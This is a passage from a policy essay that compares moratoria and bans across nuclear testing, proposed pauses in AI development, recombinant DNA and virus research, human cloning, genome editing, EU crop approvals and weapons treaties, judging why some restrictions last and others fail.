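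Moratoria on nuclear testing have been less orderly. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended tests in 1958, when they began negotiating a ban. They resumed in 1961 after the talks stalled, but still agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union announced a new moratorium in 1991 and France followed in 1992, which influenced the US Congress's decision to suspend American tests. States then negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force because it needs ratification by all 44 states that had nuclear technology. Even so, most nuclear-armed states have kept to their own moratoria, although France broke its moratorium in 1995 and soon restored it after international protests.

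Some of this restraint may have been easy. Herzog and Parson note that nuclear states can now check their warheads by other methods, so they may have less need to test. The norm against testing also matters, as the reaction to France suggests. Cleobury (2024), in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, argues that breaking a moratorium becomes politically harder the longer states have observed it. Cleobury also points out that when a state declares a moratorium on its own, it can revoke it at any time, and there are usually no inspections. Other countries would notice a nuclear explosion but might not notice secret preparations for one.

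A moratorium also does not always lead other states to negotiate. France, Russia, Britain and the United States say they have stopped producing uranium and plutonium for weapons, but this has not persuaded China and Pakistan to negotiate a treaty on the subject.

### How the AI proposals compare

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025 it published a statement seeking a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks. The AI company Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying a training run. Members of Congress, meanwhile, had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The four differ on every one of Herzog and Parson's parameters:

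| Example | Scope | Actors | Termination conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | AI laboratories bind themselves, or governments bind them | At least six months pass |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
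| Anthropic's 2026 delay | Initial training of one model | Anthropic binds itself | At least six weeks pass and Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| Proposed moratorium on state AI laws | State enforcement of laws that single out AI | Congress binds the states | Ten years pass |

The 2023 letter proposed a risk-management moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The weak point was the termination condition, because the six months could end before any rules were written. The letter also gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful" than GPT-4. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, so the letter would not count as a case under Herzog and Parson's selection rule.

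The signatories of the 2025 statement called for a prohibition that could be lifted on two conditions, scientific agreement and public approval, which makes it a moratorium in form. In practice it could last as long as a ban, because it has no end date and nobody is responsible for deciding when the conditions are met. The whaling dispute suggests that it would matter who decides. If governments had to agree that the conditions were met, a few might keep the prohibition in force indefinitely. If each government could decide for itself, the first to declare itself satisfied could end the prohibition for everyone. Anyone drafting an AI treaty would also have to design workable exit conditions.

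Anthropic's delay is the only one of these AI suspensions to have taken effect. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* (2026) reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to this work and was moving more than 100 others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if progress fell short. He does not present the delay as a step towards a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because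 authoritarian states might then build it first.

Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would gain a median of two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though the forecasting model used probably understates the effect slightly. The gain is much smaller than six weeks because the delay covers one training run while Anthropic's other research continues.

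Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable. The group estimates that if the company kept this up as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the group favours a pause. Even so, the comparison suggests that what a company suspends can matter more than how long the suspension lasts.

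Amodei, by contrast, called six weeks substantial. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, because a delay may erase much of one company's lead over competitors while hardly changing when somebody reaches a dangerous capability. A risk-management moratorium is supposed to solve this collective problem, which a company acting alone cannot solve.

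A unilateral pause can still work as a signal, as the Soviet testing moratorium did when it encouraged France and the United States to stop. Amodei hopes for a similar effect and describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards the legislation it wants. But other countries can detect a nuclear test, whereas outsiders cannot easily tell when a company had planned to start training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) makes this objection, pointing out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the delay, and that it alone decides when the work is good enough.

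In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to hold a moratorium later, but the employees did not ask for one yet. OpenAI had by then briefly paused its own model training without such tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

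The proposed moratorium on state AI laws would have restricted regulation of AI rather than AI itself. It was part of a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, and it would have barred states from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. States could still have enforced general laws that treat AI like any comparable technology, and laws that make AI easier to deploy. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) supports the moratorium, arguing that differing state rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and that existing consumer and civil rights laws would still protect the public. The Senate removed the provision in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

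This proposal meets the definition of a moratorium, and its end date is clearer than that of the 2025 statement. But it would have suspended regulation while letting the technology advance. Congress could have used the ten years to write federal rules, though the proposal did not require it to. A later bill, the FRONTIER Act of 2026, would combine federal safety rules with permanent limits on state AI laws, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's early assessment in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). Under the definitions used here, those limits would be a ban on state legislation, not a moratorium.

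## Moratoria on scientific research and biotechnology

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the usual example of one that worked. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments, and within a year they had agreed on safety measures and resumed most of the work. Suspensions of virus research, human cloning, heritable genome editing and genetically modified crops have had longer and more complicated histories.

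### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. American laboratories learned to do this in the early 1970s, and some researchers worried that putting new genes into ordinary laboratory bacteria might create new pathogens. After scientists discussed the methods at a research conference in June 1973, the organisers asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the risks.

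In July 1974 the committee, about a dozen eminent scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked scientists throughout the world to put off the two types of experiment it considered most hazardous. The voluntary pause was to last until the hazards had been better assessed or there were ways to stop altered organisms from spreading. Some researchers thought the dangers too small to justify a pause, but Herzog and Parson report that all of them complied.

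In February 1975 scientists met lawyers, officials and journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The lawyer Alexander Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that worry about the dangers had prompted the meeting but that most participants were excited about doing the work. The participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each group to safety measures, many already used in infectious disease laboratories. They then lifted the moratorium for everything except work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and experiments that used more than ten litres of culture. A minority strongly objected. The pause had lasted about seven months for most of the suspended work.

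The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It chose not to issue binding regulations because it wanted to be able to change the rules easily and feared that support for the voluntary rules would fade if it took too long. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, as did most private biotechnology companies, which had no legal duty to follow them but wanted to avoid the stricter bills then before Congress. NIH began revising the guidelines within months, as evidence showed that scientists had overestimated the risks. Researchers have since done millions of experiments without a hazardous incident, according to Herzog and Parson.

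The pause lasted only a few months, but the guidelines it led to are still in force fifty years later, though much revised. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace them with a policy covering all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) states that the policy would apply to all such research at any institution receiving NIH money, whoever funded the project. NIH's comparison of the current and proposed rules (2026) adds that each institution would need NIH's approval of a written promise to comply, renewed every four years.

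### What Asilomar left out

The fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting revived an argument about whose interests the meeting had served. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* recounts that about 300 people from six continents gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss the future of biotechnology. Luis Campos, a historian of science and the lead organiser, told them that people remember the 1975 meeting in three competing ways. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists these as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an attempt by an elite to escape regulation.

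The most developed criticism from the anniversary is close to the third. *Taking responsibility* argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which matters more than its specific rules. It argues that self-government may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' freedom for a while, but has produced distrust in the long run.

Critics also say that scientists defined the problem too narrowly. The organisers focused on laboratory accidents and left biological weapons and human genetic modification off the agenda. Herzog and Parson confirm that the resulting safety rules did not address deliberate misuse, although scientists had raised the concern in 1973. The Soviet Union was by then secretly applying genetic engineering to weapons. Treating the problem as one of containment also meant that molecular biologists and microbiologists would be the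 ones to solve it, because they knew the most about containment.

Defenders reply that the rules were cautious and that NIH could relax them when the evidence allowed. This is a good answer to the charge that scientists wrote lenient rules for themselves. The scientists also didn't have complete control, since the NIH director insisted on public hearings despite their scepticism. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own temporary halt and asked a board of residents to review the risks. The board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, so outsiders reached much the same conclusion about safety. But the defenders' reply does not address the complaint about scope, because a rule can be very cautious about leaks and still have no bearing on what people later do with the technology.

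Some scientists had the opposite complaint. The geneticist James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. The Asilomar meeting had settled how most scientists would proceed, but the public dispute continued. By 1977 some legislators wanted to control the research and some activists wanted to ban it, and the controversy left Berg hardly any time for laboratory work.

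### Virus research: a pause by scientists

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. They do this to anticipate how viruses might evolve and to help design vaccines. In 2011, teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had altered a dangerous bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. American and Dutch authorities at first tried to limit what the teams published, but both papers appeared in 2012. Some critics feared that terrorists would use the results, while others feared an accidental release and thought nobody should do the work.

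In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on this kind of experiment with the bird flu virus. They extended it indefinitely in March. They said they wanted to explain the benefits of the work, describe the existing safety measures and give governments time to review their policies. In early 2013 they announced that they would resume in countries that had approved guidelines. The risk assessment that NIH had called for was still unfinished, and most countries, including the United States, had not adopted specific rules.

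Herzog and Parson class both this pause and the 1974 recombinant DNA pause as risk-management moratoria led by insiders, the people who do the risky work. They judge the 1974 pause highly effective. Scientists used the time to assess the risks and write controls, enough people accepted the controls for most of the work to resume, and the first guidelines were strict enough that NIH could later loosen them without accidents.

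In their view, the flu pause favoured insiders too much. The researchers' statements suggested they saw unfounded public fear as the main problem and intended to use the pause to educate people while keeping control. A small circle dominated the discussions. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson called the result "an academic exercise of self-justification".

The pause failed to protect the researchers from outside control, though their conduct was not the only reason. The US government stepped in after several of its laboratories had widely publicized safety failures in 2014. Without those failures, the flu researchers might have kept public confidence a little longer. The comparison with 1974 is still useful because researchers complied well both times. The flu researchers lost support because outsiders did not believe anyone had seriously considered stopping.

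### Virus research: pauses by the US government

In October 2014 the Obama administration suspended federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. It asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The suspension was to end once the government completed a broad review and adopted a new policy, which officials expected to take about a year. It affected only about two dozen experiments, but some researchers complained that it stopped routine work on flu vaccines and hindered the response to MERS.

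The review took more than three years. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for examining the riskiest proposals one by one. The government replaced this procedure with a broader policy in 2024.

President Trump halted funding again in May 2025, through an executive order on the safety of biological research. NIH ended support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, as the order defined it, by foreign institutions in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended support for other such research at least until a new policy took effect, and it allowed no exceptions. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

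The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) turns the central part of that suspension into a permanent ban on federal funding. It defines research as "dangerous" if it could have serious consequences for society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful. A single independent body reviews borderline projects, decides whether they fall outside the definition and then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

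Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but it sets no expectation that the prohibited research will resume. That makes it a funding ban under the definitions used here. Herzog and Parson expected the 2014 pause to lead to controls and then resumption, and it did. The 2025 suspension began similarly, but research in the prohibited category will not regain federal funding.

The review body matters even for projects that are allowed to continue. The suspension ends when agencies have issued guidance and set up the new review procedures, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Projects NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until NIH issues its own rules. The guidance was due in mid-November, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the NIH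 rules as pending. By then some researchers had waited eighteen months for a decision about whether their work was dangerous.

The policy applies to institutions that receive federal money for life-science research. It encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight but cannot require it, and it states that stopping all dangerous research would take new legislation. It does not cover purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved, though the White House will convene a group to monitor advances that combine biology and AI.

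Scientists disagree about the new rules on gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected to the policy's broad categories and said that shutting down such research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. An ASM officer said the country should spend money on safer facilities and training instead. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear that vague wording will leave researchers unsure what the government will fund.

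Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* largely welcomes the policy, including its case-by-case review, because no list can cover everything biologists may discover. He is right that lists go out of date. But a broad definition leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it, so the long wait for a working review body matters more.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. They had moved the nucleus of the cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Nobody could yet clone a person, but within ten days President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private researchers to hold off. The main biotechnology trade association immediately agreed to a moratorium and warned against hasty laws that might ban the copying of human cells for medicine.

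Clinton gave a national bioethics commission ninety days to consider human cloning. The commission called cloning to produce a child "morally unacceptable" but had trouble agreeing on ethics, so it relied heavily on the health risks to the child. It recommended a legal moratorium of three to five years. Herzog and Parson think this reasoning made the restriction fragile, because the health risks might shrink as the science improved while the moral objections stayed the same.

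Congress never passed a cloning ban. In 1998 a scientist announced a plan to clone people before Congress could prohibit it. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, responded that any such experiment would need its permission. Some senators wanted a criminal ban on making any human embryo with the method that produced Dolly the sheep, including embryos for medical research. Drug companies, medical organisations and research groups campaigned against their bill, and opponents blocked it in the Senate.

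Disagreement over cloning for research prevented a United Nations treaty on human cloning. France and Germany proposed a convention against reproductive cloning in 2001, but the United States and others wanted to prohibit all human cloning, including for research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, wording that each side could interpret in its own way. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) observes that treaties prohibiting an activity usually exempt legitimate research, but states could not agree on which cloning research was legitimate.

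Many countries passed national bans, and some found them hard to draft. A 1990 British law regulating human embryos described them as the product of fertilisation. In November 2001 a court held that the law therefore did not cover embryos made by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep. Parliament banned reproductive cloning less than three weeks later, and higher courts eventually overturned the court's ruling. Reynolds had warned that a broad ban on nanotechnology would also block useful work, and Herzog and Parson add that a narrow moratorium becomes less effective as scientists invent methods it does not cover.

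No one has shown convincingly that they have cloned a baby. Law and professional disapproval may be part of the reason, but cloning is also inefficient and dangerous for the offspring, and few people want it. Human cloning is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than one might expect from the number of bans.

### Embryo research and budget riders

The United States has restricted embryo research mainly by limiting federal funding. In 1974 Congress suspended funding for research on living embryos and fetuses until a commission reported. The health department lifted the moratorium in 1975 but required an ethics board to review each proposal. The board's charter and funding expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them. Researchers still needed the board's approval, so the lapse amounted to a ban on federal funding that the government had never voted for.

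Congress made the restriction formal in 1985 and removed it in 1993. Since 1996 it has attached a condition called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to every annual health budget. The amendment denies federal money to research that destroys human embryos. It expires with each budget, so opponents of embryo research have had to win its renewal every year. George W. Bush interpreted it to allow funding for work on existing stem cell lines, and Barack Obama extended this to new lines from donated embryos.

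Herzog and Parson think the riders did substantial damage to early-stage science, because it is too far from a product to attract private investors. But research continued throughout with state and private money. The riders stopped the federal government from paying for research that many taxpayers thought wrong, but could not stop the research itself.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In 1985, NIH announced that it would not "at present" consider proposals for it, and it has declined to consider them ever since. The phrase suggested a temporary policy, but NIH gave no condition for ending it. In SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, Josh Horton cites this case as a moratorium whose vague terms made it a ban in practice.

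In December 2015, Congress added a stronger restriction, a rider that forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging any application for a trial that would involve heritable changes to an embryo. A company can't lawfully begin such a trial without first applying to the FDA, so the rider blocks even privately funded trials, which Dickey-Wicker does not. Congress has kept renewing this rider too.

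In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines prohibited this but carried no criminal penalties. In 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China then made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime. Several foreign scientists had known about He's plans but had not made them public.

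The births led to calls for a more formal halt. In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, proposed a worldwide moratorium for a fixed period. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave notice, consulted other countries and its own public, and assessed the risks and benefits. In May 2025 two international scientific societies and a trade group for cell and gene therapy companies called for a ten-year moratorium, though they cannot bind clinics or governments. The moratorium would give scientists time to study safety and the public time to debate the ethics.

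### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

By the late 1990s farmers in several countries were planting genetically modified crops, including some designed to resist pests. Majorities in several European countries disapproved of the technology, and vandals repeatedly wrecked field trials. The "mad cow" crisis had also damaged confidence in the food industry. Under a 1990 law, the EU had to approve each genetically modified crop before anyone could grow or import it. A member state could still block an approved crop on its own territory if it had justifiable concerns about health or the environment.

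In June 1999 twelve EU governments announced that they would suspend approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had stricter rules on risk assessment, labelling and tracing crops through the food supply. There were enough of them to block approvals. The EU passed new laws in 2001 and 2003 and began approving crops again in 2004. Throughout, it officially maintained that no moratorium existed and that it was only assessing applications with due care.

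The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of genetically modified crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had applied a general moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003. This broke the requirement in the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health that members complete approval procedures without undue delay. The panel also ruled against nine bans by six EU member states because no adequate risk assessments supported them. It did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. The EU did not appeal, and the ruling changed little because the EU was already approving crops again.

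Denying that it had a moratorium hurt the EU both legally and in policy terms. The WTO agreement allows provisional restrictions when scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as the government seeks more evidence and reviews its decision within a reasonable time. An openly temporary halt with a research plan might have been easier to defend under this rule, although the panel rejected this defence for the national bans because the EU's own scientists had already assessed the crops. Herzog and Parson think the halt did little to resolve doubts about risk, partly because nobody acknowledged it as a pause for that purpose and partly because opponents distrusted the experts.

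The halt may still have calmed the dispute by exhausting both sides, and violence against field trials declined. In 2015 the EU adopted a compromise that made approvals easier but let member states ban planting for reasons other than safety. Scientific reviews have found that modified crops pose health and environmental risks similar to those of conventional crops, but these findings did not persuade opponents who objected to agricultural companies or to the technology itself.

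### Small communities, public money and commercial stakes

The suspensions differed in legal form as well as length:

| Suspension | Legal form | Duration | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Voluntary | About seven months for most work | Resumption under safety measures |
| Bird flu research, 2012 | Voluntary | About a year | Resumption, then a government pause |
| US virus research funding, 2014 | Funding decision | Just over three years | Case-by-case review |
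| US virus research funding, 2025 | Executive order | At least eighteen months | Funding ban for one category, review for borderline work |
| US trials of heritable editing, 2015 | Annual budget rider | More than ten years | None so far |
| EU crop approvals, 1999 | Undeclared refusal to approve | About five years | Approvals under stricter laws |

The first two pauses were possible because the research communities were small. In 1974 few laboratories could do the work, and a dozen well-known scientists could speak for the field. The 39 flu researchers were also a small group, and their experience shows that such a group can keep to a pause without convincing outsiders to trust it. By 2018 genome editing had spread to so many laboratories that a single scientist could ignore the norm, and colleagues who knew had no duty to report the violation.

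Public funding let NIH enforce its guidelines without waiting for Congress, and it let the government act quickly in 2014 and 2025. But this power covers only researchers who need government money, which is why privately funded embryo research continued despite the riders. The power to approve products for sale or testing also covers privately funded work. The EU used it to keep genetically modified crops off the market, and the US Congress uses it, through the rider on heritable editing, to stop trials at any company.

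The recombinant DNA researchers had strong reasons to continue, including scientific fame, but almost no industry depended on their work. Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technology, was founded in 1976. Companies have supported later moratoria on activities they did not plan to commercialize. In 1997 the biotechnology industry agreed not to clone babies but defended the use of similar methods in medicine. The trade group that backed the 2025 call represents companies whose treatments do not change what patients' children inherit.

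The EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops lasted about five years, even though crop companies and exporting countries stood to lose sales and the exporting countries challenged it at the WTO. A government that controls access to its market and has public support can therefore sustain a moratorium despite large commercial stakes. Those stakes make a legal challenge more likely, however, and production can still grow elsewhere.

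The recombinant DNA researchers had all three of these conditions in 1974, so it is hard to say which mattered most. They were also fortunate that existing laboratory methods could contain the hazard and that it turned out to be smaller than they had feared. Nobody knows whether they would have kept to their moratorium if the evidence had shown that the work was too dangerous to resume.

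## Why some weapons bans hold and others fail

The states that negotiate a weapons ban are usually the ones that would have to give the weapon up. Nobody can cut off their funding or refuse them approval, as governments have done to biologists, so a ban lasts only while the states that could break it choose to comply. Results vary widely. A medieval church council outlawed the crossbow, yet by the fourteenth century European castle owners were requiring their soldiers to own one. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, and twenty years later nobody had recorded a violation. Legal scholars have compared such cases to find out why some bans last.

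### Regulation-tolerant and regulation-resistant weapons

The law of war already forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody can aim at military targets alone. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), the law professor Sean Watts argues that these principles are too vague to predict which weapons states will agree to limit. He calls a weapon regulation-tolerant if states have accepted specific legal limits on it, and regulation-resistant if they have rejected or ignored them. Watts attributes part of the difference to six traits of the weapons themselves: effectiveness, novelty, notoriety, how widely armies have deployed the weapon, whether doctors can treat its wounds by ordinary means, and how far it disrupts the existing military or social order.

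A weapon's effectiveness may matter most to whether a ban on it holds. Incendiary weapons cause terrible burns, but they can reach soldiers in fortified positions when few other weapons can. States have restricted their use near civilians but kept them lawful against soldiers. Poison gas can also get into a bunker, but it acts slowly and may blow back on the army that released it, so states found it easier to give up.

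Disruptive weapons are hard to regulate, and the states that propose limits on them are often protecting their own lead. Britain, which relied on its surface fleet, tried several times to ban submarines. Much of the public wanted limits too. At the Washington naval conference of 1922, the American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraints on submarines and 4,000 in favour of their free use. Later treaties forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe. But submarines depend on stealth and have no room for passengers, and in the Second World War almost every state with submarines broke the rule.

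Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, drew up a separate list of eight features of successful bans, counting a ban as successful if states adopted it and it limited the weapon's use. Most of the failures had two things in common: the weapon was extremely effective, and no other weapon could do the same job. Later that year Crootof, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combined the two lists into twelve factors, which fall into five groups:

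| Group | A ban is more likely to succeed if |
|---|---|
| Military value | The weapon is ineffective; other means can achieve a similar objective; the weapon is unlikely to cause social or military disruption; no state has integrated it into its forces |
| Familiarity | The weapon resembles others and people understand its effects; earlier law covers it or something similar |
| Harm | The weapon causes needless injury by the standards of current medicine; it is inherently indiscriminate |
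| Public concern | The weapon is notorious enough to stir the public and campaigners; enough states are committed to regulating it |
| Clarity and detectability | The ban is clear and narrow; others can identify violations |

Two of these factors conflict. The ideal candidate for a ban is a weapon whose effects everyone understands but that no army yet uses, and few weapons meet both conditions. Watts finds mixed evidence that novelty helps. States accepted early limits on gas and aerial bombing but resisted them on submarines and nuclear weapons.

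### Three bans made before wide use

Early bans are the most relevant to technology restraint because they require states to forgo a weapon before anyone has much experience with it. There have been very few such bans.

In 1863 Russian engineers developed a small exploding bullet for use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had modified it to explode on soft targets, including people. Tsar Alexander II called a conference, and nineteen states eventually joined the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. They renounced explosive or incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grams in wars among themselves.

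This ban began under favorable conditions. An ordinary bullet could already put a soldier out of action, so an explosive one added suffering but little military advantage. A weight limit was also easy to understand. Because the ban covered only wars among its members, Britain gave up even less, as it could still use the bullets in colonial wars. Russia may also have feared an arms race that it could not afford.

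Later ammunition made the weight limit a poor guide to which bullets caused needless suffering. Draft rules for air warfare in the early 1920s allowed explosive bullets against aircraft, and many armies came to use exploding rounds lighter than 400 grams against light armoured vehicles. Watts writes that the 1868 ban is widely regarded as obsolete, although customary law probably still contains a narrower rule against rounds designed or used to explode in the human body.

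In 1899 the first Hague Peace Conference banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons for five years. Bombing from balloons was very inaccurate, but delegates expected better airships soon. Under the definitions used here, the ban was a moratorium whose only condition for ending was a date.

By the time states met again in 1907, inventors had built aeroplanes and better airships. The conference agreed to renew the ban, but France, Japan and Russia were among the countries that never ratified the renewal, and Germany would accept it only if all the others did. An Italian pilot bombed Libya from an aeroplane in 1911. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

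The change in military value explains most of this. States could barely attack from the air when they agreed to the ban in 1899, but by 1907 several were learning to do it well and would have had more to give up. Crootof also blames the drafting, because the ban covered "other new methods of a similar nature" as well as balloons, so a government could not know what it was promising to give up.

Britain refused the 1899 ban but supported its renewal in 1907, by which time it feared that air power would weaken its naval advantage. States can therefore support a ban on a useful weapon when that weapon threatens them, but their support achieves little if the states that want the weapon don't join.

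States took about two decades to ban blinding lasers. Sweden proposed a ban in the 1970s, but other states doubted that blinding caused unnecessary suffering and worried that a ban would affect their other military lasers. Sweden and Switzerland revived the idea in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, then gathered experts to study what lasers do to the eye and how sudden blindness affects people. Many governments still thought of the weapon as science fiction, so the ICRC compared it to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could blind people. The United States dropped its opposition that year, and states added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike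 indiscriminately.

The protocol bans members from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed ... to cause permanent blindness", whether blinding is "their sole combat function" or "one of their combat functions". Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, mark targets and damage optical equipment, even if they blind somebody "as an incidental or collateral effect". They may dazzle people temporarily, as American troops did at checkpoints in Iraq. They may also use lasers to kill, and Crootof calls this distinction between killing and blinding "morally bizarre". This wording does not stop members from developing or stockpiling the banned weapons.

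Almost every factor favoured the ban on blinding lasers. Watts doubts that the weapons could reach any target beyond the reach of other direct-fire weapons. Doctors could not restore the victims' sight, and although the weapon was new, people already understood blindness. Crootof thinks it may be the most successful weapons ban ever. But states lost little by accepting it, so it is more useful as an example of careful drafting than as proof that governments will give up a weapon they badly want.

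### Whether early rules help even when they fail

Some international relations scholars defend early rules that seem to fail. They argue that negotiators rarely start from nothing, and that a weak or short-lived rule can supply wording and precedents for a stronger one. Assessments of an early rule should therefore consider both its effect on the weapon and any later law that builds on it.

In the 1890s Britain began making dum-dum bullets, which expanded in the body instead of exploding and so did not break the terms of the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration against exploding bullets. Critics said they broke its spirit, and in 1899 the Hague conference prohibited them. Some of Britain's rivals may have voted for the ban mainly to deprive Britain of a useful bullet. Britain accepted the ban in 1907 anyway, and Watts finds that states have complied with it fairly well since.

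The balloon ban had successors too. The 1907 conference prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means", which included aircraft. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted fuller rules for air warfare. States never ratified them, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. The countries fighting the Second World War also tried at first to avoid bombing cities. States did not formally agree on rules for attacking land targets from the air until 1977.

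The argument is convincing for bullets, because the two weapons were alike and supporters of the second ban openly relied on the first. It is weaker for bombing, because seventy years separate the 1907 conference from the 1977 rules, and the air raids of those years may have done more than the early drafts to produce the later law. The later law also restrains something different. The 1899 declaration would have banned bombing from the air, whereas the modern rules allow bombers and limit what they may attack. These rules protect civilians, but they regulate a technology that states had failed to give up.

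The claim is also hard to disprove, since almost any new law has some older rule behind it. A fair test would include early rules that led nowhere. The submarine rules may be one example, because they technically remain in force, but in practice navies follow the general law of war and custom.

### What so few cases can show

Watts and Crootof between them examined about fourteen kinds of weapon or warfare and listed twelve factors. With so few cases, many combinations of factors would fit the history equally well. The factors also tend to occur together. An ineffective weapon is usually one that armies have not adopted and can easily replace, so the record cannot show which of these facts made states willing to ban it.

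A weapon's effectiveness is also hard to judge, even in hindsight. Watts explains the ban on chemical weapons partly by their ineffectiveness, while Crootof says that they have proved useful in many situations and that the ban works anyway. If scholars can disagree about the most important factor in a well-known case, a government will find it much harder to assess a weapon that doesn't exist yet. In 1899, for example, nobody could have reliably estimated the military value of aircraft.

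One factor, state commitment, nearly restates the outcome it is meant to explain. Committed states will adopt a ban and keep to it, but that does not explain why they are committed. Whether a ban has held is also open to dispute. The 1868 declaration can be judged a failure because armies still use small explosive projectiles, or a success because armies do not design them to explode inside people.

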